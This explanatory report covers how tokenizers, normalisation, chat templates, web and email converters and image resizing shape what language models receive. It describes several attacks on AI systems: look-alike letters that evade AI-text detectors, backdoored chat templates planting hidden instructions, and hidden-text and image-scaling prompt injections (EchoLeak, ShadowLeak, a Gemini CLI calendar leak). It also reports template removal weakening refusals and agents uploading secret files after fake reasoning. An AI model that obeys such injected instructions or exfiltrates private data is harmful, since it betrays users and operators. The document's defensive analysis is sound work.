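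Small models that classify text are often easier to mislead. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), swapping some letters for look-alikes cut the hit rate of a detector of AI-written text from 100% to 59%. The paper suggests that the swaps turned common tokens into rare or unknown ones. The detector was based on RoBERTa, an older language model. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that RoBERTa's tokenizer splits altered words into pieces without marking them as unknown, so rare sequences of pieces are a likelier cause of the drop than unknown tokens.

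Altered text also takes up more tokens, which matters if a detector has a length limit. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) used a limit of 512 tokens, which cut off the end of 5.2% of the clean texts, 87.3% of those with look-alike letters and 99.4% of those with invisible spaces. Because models differ so much in how they handle these characters, a filter can process the same text differently from the model it protects.

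### Normalisation and its cost

*Normalisation* maps variants of a character to one form, usually before the tokenizer runs. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect models, describes several standard forms. NFC joins the letter and the accent, and NFD separates them. NFKC joins them too, but also replaces variants such as superscripts with plain characters. This can change the meaning, as when 10² becomes 102.

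None of the standard normalisation forms turns a Cyrillic "a" into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters. Software needs a separate table of look-alikes to do that. In October 2026, Mady and colleagues published a detector of AI-written text that combines such a table with standard normalisation and the removal of invisible characters. They tested normalising the training texts, the texts to be checked, or both. The table below gives the share of altered AI-written texts that the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts.

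| Training texts | Texts to be checked | Caught with look-alikes | Caught with invisible spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Unchanged | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Unchanged | Normalised | 96.98% | 96.98% |

The paper's summary compares the first row with the last, but those detectors were trained differently. The second and third rows differ only in whether the texts to be checked were normalised. The benefit between those two rows is smaller but still substantial. After normalisation, the detector caught altered texts as often as unaltered ones.

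Normalising the training texts did harm because the training collection deliberately included altered copies of many texts. Normalisation made these copies identical to the originals, so the software deleted them as duplicates and the detector had no altered text to learn from. In a sample from one of the collections, this removed 35.4% of the texts.

The same procedure would damage many legitimate texts. It strips accents, so "résumé" becomes "resume". Its table of look-alikes would replace some letters in Russian text with Latin ones, leaving words that mix two alphabets. It also collapses repeated spaces, but the meaning of a Python program depends partly on its indentation. This damage is acceptable in a detector, which outputs only a score, but not in a chat assistant, which may have to quote, translate or edit the original text.

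Graves warns that stripping all zero-width characters, a common type of invisible character, would break some Indian scripts and emoji. A family emoji may consist of several people linked by invisible joiners, and removing the joiners splits it into separate faces. The right rules also depend on the language. *grapheme-kit* (2026), a software package for Tamil and Sinhala, removes joiners from Tamil text but has a separate set of corrections for Sinhala. Mady and colleagues tested only English and leave open whether their method would work for other scripts.

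Boucher and colleagues tried a different defence. They turned the text into an image and read it back with OCR, so that the model's input would match what a person sees. In tests on a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alike letters. But the OCR engine sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the model's translation score by 6.2%.

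### How numbers and languages are split

Awkward splits also occur in text without unusual characters. *perturber* (2026), a service for testing models with small edits to their input, notes that "Hello" and "hELLo" produce different tokens. It lists twelve cases in which a small, plausible edit to a question led a model to a wrong answer.

Numbers are a clear example. The tokenizer of Llama 3.1 cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. People group digits from the right, as in 1,000,000, so that each group stands for units, thousands or millions. Grouping from the left loses this alignment:

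| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 750 \| 0 | 480 \| 0 | 123 \| 00 |
| From the right | 7 \| 500 | 4 \| 800 | 12 \| 300 |

In the first row, the digit groups in the sum don't match up with those in the numbers being added. In the second row they do, so a model can add 500 and 800, write 300 and carry 1 to the thousands.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Without any further training, it answered 36.5% correctly with the tokenizer's usual grouping of digits and 70.2% with digits grouped from the right. The usual grouping therefore kept the model from using much of its arithmetic ability. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the gap may be much smaller in current models. Products that pass sums to a calculator or run code can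 avoid the problem.

Tokenizers also split some languages more finely than others, because their vocabularies contain few entries for languages that were rare in the sample used to build them. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) found that Qwen3's tokenizer splits nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Armenian, almost character by character. A Tamil word of eight characters may therefore need about eight tokens, while a common English word of the same length needs only one.

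Providers often charge by the token and limit how many a model can accept. If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same content, a document in that language costs twice as much to process and reaches the limit at half the length. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the model would then have to rely on search for more of a long document. *The African Language Tax* (2026) examines these penalties in price, speed and usable length for African languages. It compares 11 tokenizers, including those of Gemma 4 and Llama 4, so the issue also affects recent models.

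The same paper warns that normalisation that separates accents from letters could double the number of tokens in scripts with many accents. For Indian languages, *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) found that normalising the text used to build a tokenizer reduced the average from 1.695 to 1.663 tokens per word, or by about 2%. That reduction is far too small to offset a vocabulary that covers a language badly.

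### How well models tolerate unusual splits

A tokenizer always splits the same string in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. "Cat" could be one token, "c" and "at", or three single letters. Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks and found that they often performed well on these alternative splits, even though models rarely encounter them in training. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance when the researchers split the text at random, and 90.8% when they split it into single characters.

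Finer splits even helped with some tasks that depend on spelling or symbols. When text was split into single characters, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting letters and from 68.6% to 82.9% at identifying what a piece of code does.

The tolerance appears during instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests. Before this stage, models seem to treat strangely split text as misspelled and continue it with more misspellings. Afterwards they still treat the text as misspelled but answer in normal prose. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes the tolerance to models reassembling words internally. Zhuo and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because models that rewrote the noisy maths problems produced whole words instead of copying letters one at a time.

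Models are less tolerant outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test with six benchmarks in 27 languages, leaving out the nine languages that Qwen3 already splits almost completely. The table gives the average loss relative to each model's usual performance.

| Study | Model | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.6% | 9.2% |
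| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B was tested in both studies, and its losses were about twice as large in the multilingual one. The benchmarks differ, so language may not explain the whole gap. Much of the loss remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only alternative splits of nearly the same length as the usual one, so longer token sequences can't explain all of it.

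Users can't normally choose how a product splits their text, but developers can change it when they trim or extend a vocabulary after training. GlitchPatch's replacements for glitch tokens also rely on models tolerating unusual splits, so they might work less well in languages where models handle such splits badly.

Larger models tolerate such changes somewhat better. On a multilingual question-answering test, the loss from random splits was 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 10.8% for the 14-billion version. Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3-8B on English questions split in many different ways. On a science test, its average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with normal splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. They describe this as an improvement in robustness, but the model remained about as sensitive to random splits, with a relative loss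 of 8.5% before the training and 8.6% after it.

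## Chat templates, Markdown and HTML, where text is read as markup

A tokenizer's vocabulary includes *control tokens*, which are reserved for marking structure, such as the start of a user's turn. Software adds them according to the model's chat template to separate the operator's instructions from the user's questions and from the contents of documents. Web pages and emails also mark structure, usually with HTML. In all these formats the marks are in the same stream as the content, so a lost mark, or content that resembles one, can change how the next program or model treats the text.

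### From three messages to one string

Suppose the insurance clerk's assistant has a tool that opens the surveyor's report. The model now needs three messages: the operator's standing instructions, the clerk's question and the text of the report. A typical template joins them as follows:

1. It writes a marker that opens a turn, the role name "system", the operator's instructions and a marker that closes the turn.
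2. It wraps the clerk's question in the same markers, with the role name "user".
3. It wraps the report in the same way, with the role name "tool".
4. It writes another opening marker and the role name "assistant", and leaves that turn unfinished.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write such strings as formulas. With *b* and *e* for the markers that begin and end a turn, and *m*₁ to *m*₃ for the messages, the clerk's string is:

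*b* ⊕ system ⊕ *m*₁ ⊕ *e* ⊕ *b* ⊕ user ⊕ *m*₂ ⊕ *e* ⊕ *b* ⊕ tool ⊕ *m*₃ ⊕ *e* ⊕ *b* ⊕ assistant

The symbol ⊕ means that one piece directly follows another. The tokenizer turns each marker into a reserved number, and the model continues the unfinished turn by writing a reply. When the model produces the closing marker, the software stops the generation and displays the reply.

The model has no separate input that identifies the speaker. It receives instructions, questions, retrieved pages and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains. Developers train models to give the operator's text the most authority and to treat tool output as information, not as commands, but only the markers record which text is which. Without them, the operator's rules, the clerk's question and the surveyor's sentences would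 run together with nothing to show who wrote each part.

### Faulty templates in released models

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is known for calling tools well. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes a developer's test of Kimi K2 on a benchmark of about 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls with no formatting errors, while the same model running on vLLM produced 218.

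The developer found that the prompt ended right after the user's message, without the text that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's template added that text only if the software passed it a particular setting. vLLM discards settings that a template doesn't explicitly declare, as a security precaution, and Kimi's template hadn't declared this one. The model had no assistant turn to complete, so it continued the conversation as plain text. Neither program reported an error.

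Another fault appeared when an earlier message in the conversation was empty. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template, which was written for text, copied the list's programming notation into the prompt. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid tool calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls still failed, some because the model called tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's service has a component that blocks such calls, so the model's reputation for reliability came partly from other software.

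The Kimi family has had other template faults. A changelog reproduced by FriendliAI (2025) records an earlier bug that broke tool calls in multi-turn conversations. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports that a stray "none" in the prompt interfered with the later Kimi K2.5. Fireworks, which sells access to hosted models, advises developers to compare a published template with the output of the model maker's own service before using it.

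Microsoft's Phi-4 had similar trouble in January 2025. Unsloth, a company that makes software for adapting models, found that the template always opened an assistant turn, even when the software running the model hadn't requested one. It also found faults in the tokenizer's settings. The programmer Simon Willison had noticed a closing marker printed at the end of Phi-4's answers, and in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* he attributed it to these bugs. Unsloth's corrected version matched or beat Microsoft's on a public leaderboard, but the company had also converted the model to a different architecture format, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the template.

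Microsoft took almost a month to adopt the tokenizer fixes, according to a user's complaint titled *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*. By then many people had downloaded the faulty version, and the user expected most of them never to replace it. OpenAI's gpt-oss also needed template fixes, which Unsloth (2025) published in August 2025, the month of the model's release.

In the developer discussions that Nguyen and colleagues collected, users of a converted copy of Mistral-Nemo reported poorer answers and "persona shifts", or changes in the assistant's character, which they blamed on a broken tokenizer and inconsistent prompt formatting. A user of another Mistral model described an endless run of empty tokens that crashed the service. Nguyen and colleagues link such loops to mishandled stopping tokens or to mismatches between the tokenizer, the model and the software that runs it. These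 are users' own diagnoses, without the controlled before-and-after comparison that the Kimi developer made.

### Weaker refusals

Developers teach chat models to refuse harmful requests mostly through conversations that follow the template, and some of that training doesn't carry over to text in another format. Jiang and colleagues gave eight models 520 harmful requests and used another model to judge the answers. When they removed the control tokens, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 50.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 0% to 12.7% for Llama 2 7B.

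Replacing Llama 3's template with another model's had almost no effect, and the rate stayed at or below 1.5%. GPT-3.5's rate, however, rose from 6.3% to about 77% with either no template or another model's. The researchers couldn't run these tests on Claude or Gemini because the companies' interfaces apply the template automatically and don't let users omit it.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the template separately. The table shows how often three small open models gave harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

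| Model | Full template | Without boundary markers | Without role markers | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 32.1% |

Llama did worst with no template, while Qwen and, by a small margin, Gemma did worst with an incomplete one. A damaged template can therefore be more harmful than a missing one. All three models date from 2024 and are much smaller than the models in leading products, which may be less affected by such damage.

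*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It finds that a model's internal signs of a harmful request are concentrated at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. A template that omits those tokens removes the place where these signs normally appear.

The dependence on format also affects later training. Budathoki and colleagues trained small models to imitate larger ones on harmless tasks, a technique called distillation, and then tested them all with the usual chat template. On another set of harmful requests, Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 16.0% to 51.4% when the training examples used the chat template, but only to 19.2% when they didn't. The researchers suggest that training on many harmless examples in chat format weakens the link between the template's markers and refusing.

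The paper names the small model's template as the main cause, but its results don't clearly support this. When only the small model used the chat template, Gemma's rate rose to just 18.3%. The large increase appeared only when the larger model it imitated used the template too. Training without the template also improved the small models' ordinary answers less, so developers who drop it would give up some of that improvement.

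Attempts to repair a model's safety training can be just as sensitive to chat templates. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested one repair method on Llama 2. The model gave harmful answers to 3.1% of requests when the templates matched and 46.3% when they didn't. A safety score obtained with one template may therefore not hold for a copy of the model that runs with another.

### Tampering with templates in shared files

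Many people run open models from GGUF files, which combine a model's weights, tokenizer settings and chat template in a single download. The template is a small program that can contain conditions and loops, and it runs every time someone uses the model. Model makers usually publish only full-size weights, which other people compress into GGUF files and share. Whoever makes a GGUF file therefore also controls its template.

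In April 2026, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, and found 3,130 distinct chat templates in them (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). Hugging Face keeps no record linking the template in a copied file to the model maker's original.

The researchers altered chat templates to add a hidden instruction when the user's message contained a certain ordinary phrase. Otherwise, the altered template produced exactly the same string as the original. They tested 18 models with the original and altered templates, each with and without the phrase, on 500 factual questions per condition. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template was used with the phrase, and stayed within about two percentage points of normal in the other conditions. The wrong answers were fluent and close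 to the truth, so a user would have had little reason to doubt them.

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, never changed, so inspecting them would find nothing. Altered templates also made models include a chosen web address in their answers, with average success rates between 67% and 90% depending on how openly the address appeared. In AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, altered templates diverted GPT-OSS-20B from its task in 69% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 19%. A defence that marks incoming emails and web pages as untrusted didn't help, because the template had placed the instruction among the operator's own instructions.

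Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, where the platform's scanners raised no warning, and later removed them. The scanners look for malware and for files that run code when a program loads them, but these templates contained only ordinary text and standard template commands. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, and neither committed to a fix. Because they made all the altered files themselves, their results show that such tampering works but don't measure how often it happens.

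A developer can compare the template in a downloaded file with the model maker's official version. This check takes little effort and would expose an added instruction, but it would also flag the templates that many organisations customise for good reasons. It is also reliable only if the official version is sound. For almost a month after Phi-4's faults became known, the check would have passed Microsoft's faulty tokenizer and template files and flagged Unsloth's repaired ones. A signed record of who changed a template, and when, would be more informative than a simple match.

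### What web and email converters keep and drop

A browser receives a web page as HTML (text in which tags mark headings, links and tables), along with style rules and programs. It applies the rules, runs the programs and displays the result. Many AI products instead convert the page to plain text or Markdown, a simpler format that marks headings, lists and links with a few symbols.

The most basic converters delete the tags and keep the words between them, including words that the browser hides. Ordinary pages have many of these, in collapsed menus, labels for screen readers and text meant only for small screens. The converters also lose colours, layout and anything that the page's scripts would have added after loading. If a shop crosses out an old price of £80 and puts £60 beside it, the model may receive both prices with no sign of which is current.

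Other converters try to extract only the main article. This removes most menus and hidden labels, but it may also remove a table or a correction at the foot of the page because it doesn't look like part of the article. Converters that first load the page in a real browser can check which text is visible, but they are slower and more complicated.

An email often contains both a plain-text version and an HTML version, and the two don't have to match. Mail programs usually display the HTML, so if the converter uses the plain text, the model may read something the recipient never sees. This is another parser differential.

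*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack called ShadowLeak, in which visually hidden instructions in an email's text could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a connected Gmail inbox and send private data to an outside address. The request carrying the data would come from ChatGPT's own servers, so a company monitoring its employees' machines might not notice it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

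Hidden text doesn't always work, because the model may not follow it. Ye and colleagues hid ordinary fake commands in a web page and asked agents to summarise the page. Most models followed the commands in at most 2% of attempts, but gpt-oss-20b followed them in 26%. PDFs and other documents can also contain invisible text.

### EchoLeak

Conversion also happens after the model answers. Models often write replies in Markdown, which the chat product turns into formatted text with working links and images. Opening a link or loading an image sends a request to another server, and the address can contain data. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. Instructions in a phishing email could make Copilot retrieve messages from the inbox and hide their contents in a link, which the user still had to click. Researchers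 found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a more serious flaw in the same product. Copilot could treat text in an outsider's email as instructions while it had access to private company data and a way to send that data out.

The researchers described EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability, meaning that the user didn't have to click anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker could have obtained any data in Copilot's context, the material it had collected to answer a question. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" shouldn't be able to "relate to privileged data".

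Microsoft completed the fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. It rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5. Under both ratings, an attacker could cause the leak over a network without an account or any action by the user.

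*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Willison, 2025) describes the flaw as one of a series of similar flaws in at least a dozen products. Willison calls the conditions for them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The failure required the model to follow the email, but it also required software that put the email beside confidential files and software that acted on the reply.

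### Keeping user text from becoming a control token

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, classifies EchoLeak as command injection, a type of fault much older than language models. It occurs when a program receives data and commands through the same channel and treats the data as a command. Database programmers largely solved their version of the problem by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as commands.

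Chat systems can similarly read ordinary text as control tokens. Many first apply the template to build one long string, then run the tokenizer, which replaces every marker in the string with its reserved number. The tokenizer can't distinguish a marker written by the template from the same characters in a user's message or a web page. Nguyen and colleagues found a developer's report that people could exploit this to redefine an assistant's system prompt.

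The standard remedy is to tokenize each message separately as ordinary text, then add the control tokens. If a message contains the characters of a marker, the tokenizer splits them into several normal tokens, and the marker's reserved number never appears. A programmer can still ask about the marker, because the model receives its spelling. Users in the discussion that Nguyen and colleagues cite proposed having software insert the control tokens after tokenization.

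Some developers check the messages inside the template instead. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, a community version of the template for OpenAI's open models, checks messages from every role for smuggled control tokens. The check is on by default, but whoever runs the model can turn it off. If such a check deletes or rejects markers, it also blocks the programmer's legitimate question.

Neither approach works if the template uses ordinary words as markers. Developers complained that the template for Nvidia's ChatQA model marks the user's turn with the plain text "User:". This isn't a reserved token, so there is no special token to keep out of the message. If the surveyor's report included an interview transcript that labeled the interviewee's answers "User:", each answer could look like a new request from the clerk.

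Even when role markers are perfectly protected, a model can misidentify who is speaking because it also relies on style. To study this, Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigns to each token. The training examples were identical web passages wrapped in the markers of five different roles, so they differed only in their markers. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning.

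With the correct markers, the classifiers gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being the model's reasoning. The average was 83% with all markers removed and 85% when the markers labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The model seemed to recognise its reasoning by its style, even when the markers were wrong.

The same weakness also affected models' actions. When a web page contained fake reasoning in the model's own style as well as a fake command, agents uploaded a secret file in 56 to 70% of attempts. In a related test, rewriting the fake reasoning in another style while keeping its argument cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%. The tested models included GPT-5 and gpt-oss, and newer models may be less vulnerable. None of these attacks needed a forged control token, so encoding user text correctly wouldn't have stopped them.

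Models do respond to the markers, since removing them weakened refusals in the experiments by Jiang and by Budathoki. But the markers don't reliably outweigh style when the two conflict. Encoding also doesn't protect against an altered template, which writes real control tokens around the attacker's words.

Developers can reduce the damage by limiting what a misled model can do. Amazon's Q for Business, another workplace assistant, had a flaw that let data leak through links. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed it by no longer rendering links. An injected instruction might still have changed an answer, but it could no longer leak the company's data through a link.

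## Image resizing and the picture the model receives

An injected instruction can also reach a model inside a picture. If software shrinks the picture before the model receives it, words that were unreadable at full size may become readable, and clearly visible marks may disappear. Both effects come from *resampling*, which means computing the pixels of a resized image from those of the original.

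### How software shrinks a picture

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale picture, each pixel usually has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and in a colour picture each pixel has three such values. To halve a picture's width, software has to produce one pixel from every two in each row.

The simplest method, *nearest-neighbour* resampling, copies the closest original pixel and ignores the others. Suppose a row of thin black and white stripes has the pixel values 0, 255, 0, 255. If the software keeps every second value, the result is solid black when it starts with the first value and solid white when it starts with the second. Both results are wrong, because the original row was half black and half white.

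The black row is an example of *aliasing*, a false pattern that appears when fine detail is sampled too coarsely. Aliasing can also produce stripes of the wrong width. Taking every fourth value from a row that repeats 0, 0, 255 gives 0, 0, 255 again. The small picture still has stripes, but each repetition covers twelve original pixels instead of three. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, samples can represent a repeating pattern reliably only if there are more than two per repetition.

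Other methods combine several pixels. *Weaponizing Images*, from the security company Radware, gives short definitions. *Bilinear* resampling takes a weighted average of the 2 × 2 block of pixels around each new position. *Bicubic* resampling uses a 4 × 4 block, with weights from a cubic curve. The outer weights are slightly negative, which makes edges look crisper. If four pixels in a row have the values 10, 90, 90 and 10, bilinear resampling gives a new pixel halfway between the middle two a value of 90, while a common bicubic formula gives (−10 + 9 × 90 + 9 × 90 − 10) / 16 = 100.

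Averaging reduces aliasing but still loses information. Two pixels with values of 10 and 90 average to 50, the same as two pixels that are both 50, so a sharp contrast and a flat grey become the same pixel.

Plain bilinear resampling can also average too few pixels when it shrinks a picture. If the picture shrinks to a quarter of its width, the method combines only two neighbouring pixels in a row and skips the next two. *Antialiasing* widens the average as the picture shrinks, so that every original pixel contributes to the result.

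### Pictures made to change when they shrink

If a few of the original pixels determine the small picture, an attacker can change only those, so that a person looking at the full-size file sees one picture and the model receives another. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) traces these image-scaling attacks to *Seeing is not believing* (Xiao and colleagues, 2019). Quiring and colleagues (2020) attributed the weakness to how the spacing of the samples interacts with the width of the averaging window. If the window is narrower than the spacing, some pixels heavily influence the result while others have no effect.

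The early attacks were usually meant to make a model mistake one object or scene for another. They mainly affected older vision systems, which required every picture to be a fixed size. Vision-language models can read text in pictures, so the hidden content can now be a written instruction.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this attack on working products in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. The main target was Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. The software shrank it, which made a hidden instruction readable, and sent the smaller version to the model without showing the user a preview. Gemini followed the instruction and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

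Besides the resizing, the calendar leak required tools that could read the calendar and send email. Zapier, a service that links applications, provided them. With these tools, the demonstration had all three elements of Willison's "lethal trifecta". Gemini CLI has a "trust" setting for each such set of tools. Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI* explains that the setting is off by default and that turning it on skips every confirmation. Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration, which turned it on, so the program did not ask the user before using the tools.

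The researchers also made the attack work on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the agent product Genspark, and Google's developer workbench, Vertex AI Studio. Vertex AI Studio displayed the picture at full size, so a user who checked the screen would not have seen the resized version the model received.

For each product, the researchers had to work out which resizing method and software it used, then prepare a picture to match. They give no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) tested a method that adapts its pictures to the target. Against one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 84.5% of attempts across several scaling factors, while fixed attacks averaged 32.1%. Keeping a product's resizing settings secret would offer limited protection, because 2026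 research cited by Cakiroglu and colleagues recovered such settings just by sending queries.

### Remedies and responses

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. OpenAI resizes pictures first and rejects only those that still exceed 30,000 patches. A size limit is simple to enforce, but users have to shrink large photos themselves.

If a product must shrink pictures, the researchers want it to show users the version the model will receive, even in command-line tools and programming interfaces. Such a preview would have exposed the instruction in the Gemini CLI demonstration. It would not help in an automated system where nobody looks at it, and a person could still miss text in almost the same colour as its background.

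Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be limiting the model's actions, so that text inside a picture can never start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. Unlike the other two remedies, this also covers instructions that were visible before resizing. The company advises against simply switching to a less vulnerable resizing method, because attacks aren't confined to the three common methods. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, also lists audio conversion and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, as processing steps that an attacker might exploit.

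SecurityWeek's report on the demonstration, *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*, included no response from Google or Genspark. Writing later for Google's AI security team, Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that engineers can't solve prompt injection once and move on. This general view fits the advice to restrict what a misled model can do, but it doesn't show whether Google changed how its products resize images.

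### How much a picture has to shrink

Words hidden in a picture become readable only at some sizes. Zhao, Ji and colleagues measured this in November 2026 with 300 computer-generated pictures, each 512 by 512 pixels (*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, 2026). Each picture combined one of 30 instructions with one of ten textured scenes. They fixed the whole set before testing any of the four target models, so they couldn't tune the pictures to those models.

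Each model was asked to describe a picture and any text in it, once at full size and once after it had been shrunk. An attack counted as successful only if the model missed the hidden instruction in the full-size version and reported it from the shrunken one. A separate model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared the descriptions with the hidden text.

| Model | Success at 64 pixels | Success at 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
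| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% |

The average fell further to 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336, and no model exceeded 10.7% at either size. Few current products would shrink a 512-by-512-pixel picture this much. It takes up only 361 of Claude's patches, so even the standard-resolution models would receive it at full size. LLaVA usually takes input of 224 to 336 pixels, sizes at which the attack rarely worked.

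The decline partly reflects how the researchers made the pictures. They trained their image generator on examples that worked at 64 pixels and used one resampling method throughout. Attacks like Trail of Bits', which used pictures prepared for a particular product's resizer, could therefore succeed more often at larger sizes than these pictures did. The success rates measure only the effect on models, and Zhao, Ji and colleagues don't claim that a person would miss the words at full size.

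A model that reads an instruction may not follow it. In another experiment, the researchers put the pictures on web pages and had two agents navigate them, one using Gemini-3-Flash and the other GPT-4o.

| Agent | Reported the hidden text (baseline) | Reported the hidden text (attack) | Took a harmful action (baseline) | Took a harmful action (attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 37.33% | 67.67% | 2.33% | 4.00% |
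| GPT-4o | 12.67% | 30.33% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

With 300 cases per agent, the last column represents 12 harmful runs for Gemini-3-Flash and 11 for GPT-4o, compared with 7 and 5 at baseline. Differences that small could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that agents notice more hidden text when they receive such pictures, but weak evidence that the pictures change what agents do. But one successful run was enough to leak a calendar in the Trail of Bits demonstration.

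Simple clean-up steps such as blurring and JPEG compression didn't stop the attack. On a separate set of 100 pictures, it succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67 to 69% of the time with these steps, probably because they preserve the coarse light and dark areas that form the words. Only ScaleGuard, the researchers' own consistency check, cut the success rate substantially.

### Different pictures that become identical

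Image-scaling attacks add something to the picture the model receives. In September 2026, Cakiroglu and colleagues studied the opposite case, where shrinking removes the detail that decides the answer. They built pairs of visibly different pictures that have opposite correct answers to the same question but reach the model as identical data. In one pair, one picture has three marks and the other has two.

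The argument starts from the fact that each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones. Let *K* stand for the resizing step, *x* for a picture, and *D* for the changes that turn *x* into a second picture. Before the final rounding,

*K*(*x* + *D*) = *K*(*x*) + *K*(*D*)

If *K* is the resizing operation and *D* is the difference between two pictures, both pictures shrink to the same result when *K*(*D*) is zero. Suppose *K* averages pairs of pixels. Changing a pair from 50, 50 to 10, 90 is a difference of −40, +40, which averages to zero. The same change would leave the average of any other pair unchanged too, as long as neither pixel went below 0 or above 255.

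These resizers store their weights as whole numbers and round only at the end, so the researchers could search for patterns that cancel exactly, without small rounding errors spoiling this equality. For comparison, they calculated 72 patterns with ordinary fractions and rounded them to whole pixel values. None worked, because about 1% of the resized values still differed.

Shrinking a picture produces fewer numbers than it receives, so some patterns of pixel changes always cancel out. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove this for every resizer of the whole-number type. But a pattern is usable only if it changes no pixel by more than 255, the largest change a picture allows. When bicubic resampling halves a picture, the smallest pattern that cancels needs a change of only 3. Lanczos resampling, which combines more pixels, would need a change of at least 63,150 at the same scale, so no picture could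 contain the pattern.

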